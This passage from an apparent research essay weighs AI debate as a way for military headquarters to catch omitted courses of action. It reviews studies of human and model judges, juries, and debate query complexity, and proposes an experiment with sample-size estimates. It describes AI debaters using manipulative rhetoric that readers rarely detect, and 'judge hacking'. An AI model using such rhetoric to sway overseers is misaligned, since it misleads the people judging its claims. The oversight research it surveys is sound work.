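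The opponent in these debates also had no chance to respond to the technique, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal. In a live debate, an opponent could point out that the jargon was meaningless or the choice false. It is unclear how much this would help, because readers were poor at spotting the techniques themselves. Only 30 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had been manipulated. These readers chose that side less often than others did (48 per cent against 63), but they were no better at identifying the culprit, since distrusting a side for its style leads to the right answer only when that side is wrong.

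Even the ordinary debates did not help people find the culprit. Of the 72 people who read one, 37 chose correctly, about as many as would by guessing. This is a poor result for debate with a hidden text, which Michael and colleagues had found helpful. The innocent suspects were chosen to be plausible, and readers, unlike the judges in the earlier study, could not ask questions. Liu and colleagues did not test the same stories with only one adviser, which might have produced even worse results.

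People were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in only two of the four, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. The gap could therefore partly reflect the stories and not the order. Carro, Mester and others had earlier found, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), that language models acting as judges can favour the second speaker. A headquarters can't rely on either result to correct for order, but it can have each advocate write a speech before seeing the other's, as Carro and colleagues later did, and vary which speech the commander reads first.

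### When the judge is another model

A headquarters might let a language model judge some debates if commanders have no time to hear them all. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges on the same 100 questions, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

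Most of the larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic before judging. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, but made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

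Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and opinions of their human participants. After a debate, it judged 78.5 per cent of the COVID-19 claims correctly, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants themselves.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters may explain some of this variation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found more generally that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, but they did not deliberately vary it. Their human results fit poorly with this idea, since the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and an ordinary reader is presumably the largest of all,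 and people still benefited.

Debate helps a judge who lacks information more than one who lacks the skill to assess the arguments. A commander without the river authority's records can learn from advocates who have them. But if the commander can't tell a sound inference about river depth from an unsound one, the debate will help much less, and more capable advocates will make the unsound inference harder to recognise.

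### Several judges instead of one

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries as a possible remedy for judge hacking, since an argument that fools one person may not fool another. This works only if the jurors make different mistakes. If two of three jurors distrust all river transport, a majority vote will reject the barges, and adding more jurors who share that view won't help.

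To see whether juries would help, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority answer was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When votes from more confident people were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any procedure they tried with people. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

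Most of that gain came from reading the debate. In an overlapping sample, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading it, so voting added about one percentage point and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. The members of each group never met, and none knew that their answer would count towards a group decision.

Weighted voting works only if confident people are right more often, and the evidence on that conflicts. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 74 per cent of readers who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right. But in the detective debates, people who chose one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Rhetoric may explain part of the difference, because more confident people in the detective debates were somewhat more likely to choose the manipulated side. Giving extra weight to the most confident officers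 could therefore make a manipulated debate more dangerous.

Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, small groups read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion.

Discussion among language models could make their answers less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some a true belief about the topic and the others a false one, and had them discuss each debate. A copy that disagreed with the other two abandoned the right answer 25.8 per cent of the time if it had the true belief, but adopted the right answer only 17.7 per cent of the time if it had the false one. The copies with the true belief changed their answers more often even though they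 had reported greater confidence. Requiring the panel to agree made the results worse, with accuracy falling from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion.

Panels of seven judges drawn from different models behaved differently. A minority with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time, and a minority with the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so they can't say whether the variety of models or of personas made the difference. The judges were models that had been instructed what to believe, and officers may not give way to a majority in the same way. Even so, a headquarters that used a panel of AI judges would have good reason to collect their verdicts before they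 saw each other's.

### What the judges could choose from

In all of these experiments that had a right answer, it was among the choices. The judge might not know which statement was true or which suspect was guilty, but never had to think of a third statement or a third suspect. These experiments therefore measure how well people and models choose between given answers, not how often a debate uncovers an answer that was left out.

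The judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues only accepted or rejected the answer they were given, so they did not have to think of another one either.

For the garrison, the results apply only after somebody has named the barges. Suppose an opponent names them in half of the cases where the list omits them, and the commander then prefers them to the convoy 60 per cent of the time. The commander will choose the barges in 30 per cent of all the cases where the list omits them. The experiments with judges bear on the 60 per cent, but they don't estimate how often an opponent will name a missing option.

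| Experiment | Judges | What the judge saw | Choices before the judge | Right answer among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | A debate of one or two turns | Candidate answers to a reading question | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and marked quotations, but not the story | Two answers to a reading question | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and models | A debate, but not the text | Candidate answers to a reading question | Yes |
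| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | A debate, with the text hidden for reading questions | Candidate answers to questions of several kinds | Yes |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* | Models | A debate in which models chose or received their sides | Two positions on a subjective question | No right answer existed |
| Rahman and colleagues | People and models | A debate that cited scientific sources | One claim, to judge true or false | Yes |
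| Carro and colleagues | People and models | A debate of three rounds | Two statements, one of them true | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Six speeches, but not the story | Two suspects, one of them the culprit | Yes |

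## Can a headquarters run such a debate, and how would it be tested?

A debate about the barges is useful only if it ends before the convoy has to leave. Defenders of debate cite a theorem that a judge has to inspect only a small part of the transcript. Sceptics reply that armies want AI systems so that they can plan faster, and that a debate would use up the time saved.

### Twenty bits and eleven minutes

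*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by a problem's debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits a judge can inspect and still always reach the right answer, provided the honest side argues as well as possible. Each query inspects one bit, which is a single yes or no in the transcript or in the facts of the question.

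Their main result is that this number is small. If the question takes n bits to write down, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the question's length adds just a few queries. This holds for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, a class called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a prepared reference table for each length of question.

The proof reuses the method from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, in which the judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step the opponent chose and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries. That estimate is near the low end, because a calculation with a trillion steps would need 43 by the same method, which is still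 very few.

None of this measures a commander's reading time. "Is the river at least 1.4 metres deep at the bend tonight?" has a one-bit answer, but somebody may have to drive to the gauge to get it. The count also leaves out the time the advocates take to write everything down. The theorem still assumes that the opponent can always find the false step, an assumption that prover-estimator debate tries to avoid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models and questions about human values as open problems.

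People don't read one bit at a time either. A 100-word speech contains several thousand bits, and a commander who must answer for the decision will probably read all of it. Measured reading times are a better guide to how long this would take. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each debate, which is a reasonable first guess for the commander's time, not counting any checking of disputed facts.

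### Finding an hour in a brigade's 23

Headquarters are under pressure to plan faster. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents Goecks and Waytowich's COA-GPT program as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In the first round of the Air Force's DASH experiments, a command staff made decisions seven times faster with AI tools, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense.

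Three staff officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe for the Modern War Institute how they used AI tools in a large training exercise in Louisiana. The brigade wrote three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. It kept to the Army's rule that a headquarters takes no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. If 23 hours was the full third, the battalions had 46. Delaying the order by an hour for a debate would give them an hour less.

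In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through the brigade's defensive plan for 20 minutes while a program transcribed it. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. Changing the plan after that also means changing timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials. A debate about missing options therefore belongs after the staff has listed its options but before the order is drafted. It would probably compete with the war game for time.

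The brigade kept AI out of writing courses of action, and its staff and commander gave different reasons. The staff officers regard that work as one for human judgment. Their reason is compatible with using an AI opponent, because a person would still choose the plan. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). His reason counts against an AI opponent, because a system that misreads terrain may propose the unmanned rafts as readily as the barges. Bell still thought that AI could test courses of action.

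The brigade already did something close to a single critique. Its executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early, and took them to a planning meeting. Asking the tool which options the staff had missed would add very little time. But the officers caught the tools inventing names, confusing units and miscalculating travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. AI advocates could make the same mistakes, so a debate needs someone to check its facts.

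Other accounts suggest that a headquarters could find the hour. In a trial at the Army's staff college, 14 students took about five hours over mission analysis, the step before anyone drafts options, while two students with AI agents took two hours. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the AI version was only 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, mainly because it lacked maps and diagrams. It also left out risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. Fixing such faults would take up some of the three hours saved. This was one trial, and the article doesn't explain how the 60 per cent was calculated.

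Staff might not use a debate if it is optional. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in which Marine staff college students had a language model available. The students used it mostly at the start, and often asked one another instead. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which a team must consult the model. One of these is the comparison of courses of action, which would suit a debate well.

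The sceptics are probably right about smaller units. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, describes leaders who have one to two hours to plan after their orders change. They could ask one question about missing options, but an hour's debate would leave them little or no time to plan.

### One debate about the barges

Suppose the garrison's staff finishes its list in the eighth hour, and the commander favours the convoy. The executive officer runs the debate and, like George's custodian, argues for neither side. The two sides debate whether any feasible option is better than the convoy. "Better" means more likely to deliver 120 tonnes by the deadline, and "feasible" means possible with boats, vehicles and aircraft the garrison can obtain in time.

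Any staff officer may add an option before the first speeches, and either advocate may add one in its first speech. The list then closes, so that nobody can introduce a plan too late for the other side to answer it. Both plans go on the same one-page form, so that neither gains an advantage from being described in more detail. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that the AI referee in an Army staff college war game favoured friendly forces when students described every friendly action in detail, and gave more realistic results when they described only the main effort and key tasks.

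Each side gets three speeches of at most 100 words, the format that Carro and colleagues used, and the two sides write their first speeches without seeing each other's. The word limit makes it harder to win by length, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did before they capped its critiques. Three rounds may be too few. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 judges for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and 44 per cent thought more rounds would be useful. None said they usually decided after the first round. The commander may therefore ask each side one question at the end.

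Advocates must support every factual claim with a quotation from a dated record that both can read, and software marks genuine quotations, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. In the survey, 81 per cent of judges said they relied mostly on quotations. Records can be out of date, so an engineer officer who wrote neither plan must also check the claim that decides the debate.

The debate might then go as follows. The convoy's advocate opens with the state of the road and the escort. The opponent proposes the barges and quotes the transport register, which lists four at the lower dock, each able to carry 45 tonnes. The convoy's advocate replies that fully loaded barges need 1.8 metres of water, and the gauge at the bend showed 1.6 metres three days ago. The opponent answers that the barges need only 1.4 metres if they carry 30 tonnes each, which still makes 120 tonnes in total. In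 the last round, the convoy's advocate points out that the river had been falling by 10 centimetres a day, which would leave only 1.3 metres now. The opponent quotes a report of heavy rain upstream since the reading.

The commander has read at most 600 words, and the only remaining dispute is over the depth of the river at one bend. The engineer can reach the gauge and report back in 40 minutes. If the commander takes 11 minutes, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did, the whole debate takes about an hour, most of it spent checking the river's depth.

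The check is worth waiting for if the convoy can still leave afterwards. Suppose the barges have a 90 per cent chance of success if the water is deep enough and none if it isn't. The engineer puts the chance of enough water at five in six, so sending the barges without checking gives a 75 per cent chance of success. If the commander waits for the reading and sends the convoy instead when the river is too low, the overall chance rises to 85 per cent.

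If the enemy holds the road to the gauge, nobody can read it before the convoy's last safe departure time, and the commander has to use the engineer's estimate. The engineer puts the chance of enough water at five in six, and the barges are the better choice if it is above two in three. The staff should agree on this procedure before the debate. A rule that always sent the convoy when a claim was unverified would reward the convoy's advocate for making the dispute impossible to check, and the opposite rule would reward the opponent for proposing plans that nobody can test.

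When the decisive claim is the result of a calculation, such as the barges' arrival time, an officer can run the calculation again with different inputs. In the staff college war game, the AI referee left a friendly battalion with 75 per cent of its strength after it had attacked a larger force, and the staff thought this too optimistic. They ran the turn again with weaker air and artillery support, and the figure fell to 55 per cent. The staff realised they had been assuming weak support without saying so. Rerunning a calculation shows which assumption matters, but the calculation itself may still be wrong.

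### Removing the best option on purpose

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a debate recovers missing options. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) comes fairly close, with 50 synthetic scenarios in which a program attacks a fixed friendly plan by generating enemy responses to it. Because the program doesn't generate alternative friendly plans, it can't reveal a friendly option that was left out.

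The missing experiment would start with complete option lists and remove a strong option from half of them. A panel of planners would first rank the options in each scenario independently, and the researchers would keep only scenarios where nearly all of them put the same option first. The researchers would then know that the removed option is good and could count how often each procedure recovers it. They would replace it with a weaker option so that every list has three entries and its length doesn't reveal the removal.

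Agreement among planners will be hard to get. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four trained planners graded the same 190 items in AI-written mission analyses. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they split two against two on 26 items. Researchers testing a debate would therefore have to write many more scenarios than they could use.

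*MA-Bench* is also a good example of how to score the experiment, because it penalises wrong moves as well as omissions. About 60 per cent of the requirements that the models failed to meet were omissions, but each brief also contained three to five listed mistakes. An experiment that counted only recovered options would favour a system that suggested as many options as possible.

Officers acting as commander would then decide under one of four conditions:

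| Condition | What the officer receives in addition to the list |
|---|---|
| List alone | Nothing |
| Second list | Three options from a second AI system that has not seen the first list |
| Single critique | Up to 300 words from the second system on whether any feasible option beats the best on the list |
| Debate | The same question, with three speeches of up to 100 words from each side |

The second system should be the same model, with the same records, in all three conditions where it appears, and every officer should have the same deadline. Otherwise, debate could do better only because it gave officers more data or time. The critic must also be asked about better options as well as flaws. The comparison between critique and debate matters most, because in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, an opening critique brought nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

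The researchers would measure four things:

- *Recovery*: how often the removed option, or another that the panel rates at least as highly, reaches the officer before the decision, whoever names it.
- *False alarms*: how often an officer with a complete list abandons its best option for a new one that the panel rates lower.
- *Final choice*: how highly the panel rates the plan the officer chose, without knowing the condition.
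- *Time*: the officer's minutes, the staff's minutes and the delay before the decision.

The panel should report the recovery of omitted options separately from the final choice, because an officer may hear about the barges and still send the convoy. Before the experiment, it should also record which scenarios depend on a claim that nobody can check by the deadline.

### How many scenarios it would take

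Suppose officers with the list alone recover the removed option 30 per cent of the time, and researchers want to detect a rise to 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of scenarios with removals that each condition needs:

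n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, and the 0.4 is the average of the two recovery rates. A more cautious version of the formula gives 103.

Each condition also needs as many complete lists as removals, so 93 removals require 186 scenarios, or 744 decisions across the four conditions. The same 186 scenarios can serve all four conditions, as long as no officer sees one twice. If each officer decided four scenarios, one under each condition, 186 officers would be enough. But an officer who has just seen a missing option come up in a debate may look harder at the next list. Carro and colleagues avoided this carry-over by having each person judge only one debate, which here would take 744 officers.

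That would take a lot of work. *MA-Bench* has ten scenarios, but each comes with ten to twelve documents, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write one mission analysis by hand. Shorter scenarios would reduce the work. Researchers could also run the AI systems alone first, to see how often the removed option comes up under each procedure, and bring in officers only for procedures where it comes up reasonably often.

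Even with 93 removals per condition, the test could establish only whether debate beats the list alone. Testing all three additions against the list alone, with a correction for three comparisons, would take about 125 removals per condition. If a critique recovers 50 per cent of the removed options and a debate 60 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 388 per condition. If two procedures each recovered half the options with only 93 removals per condition, their true recovery rates could still differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so a tie would be weak evidence that they work equally well.

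### Results that would favour each view

The case for debate holds up only if debate recovers clearly more options than both the second list and the critique, raises no more false alarms, and leads to better final choices by the deadline. If it beat only the second list, that would show just that a second look helps, which the third view also predicts.

The sceptics would expect opponents to propose the barges fairly often, but officers to send the convoy anyway, or to accept more bad plans after a debate than after a critique. The effect should be strongest in scenarios where the decision depends on claims that can't be checked. If debate improved decisions there too, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

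The third view would gain support if the second list or the critique recovered about as many options as debate and led to equally good choices in less time. If the second list recovered the most options but led to worse choices, that would be a reason to combine it with a critique.

Even if debate clearly improved the lists, the gain might not justify the delay. Suppose 40 of every 100 lists omit an option better than any they include, each such option would add 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and commanders always adopt one when they hear of it. If debate raised the share of these options that are recovered from 30 to 50 per cent, it would change eight decisions in 100 and add 1.2 points to the average chance of success. If the debate takes an hour, and an hour's delay lowers the chance of success by two points, the headquarters would do better on average without it.
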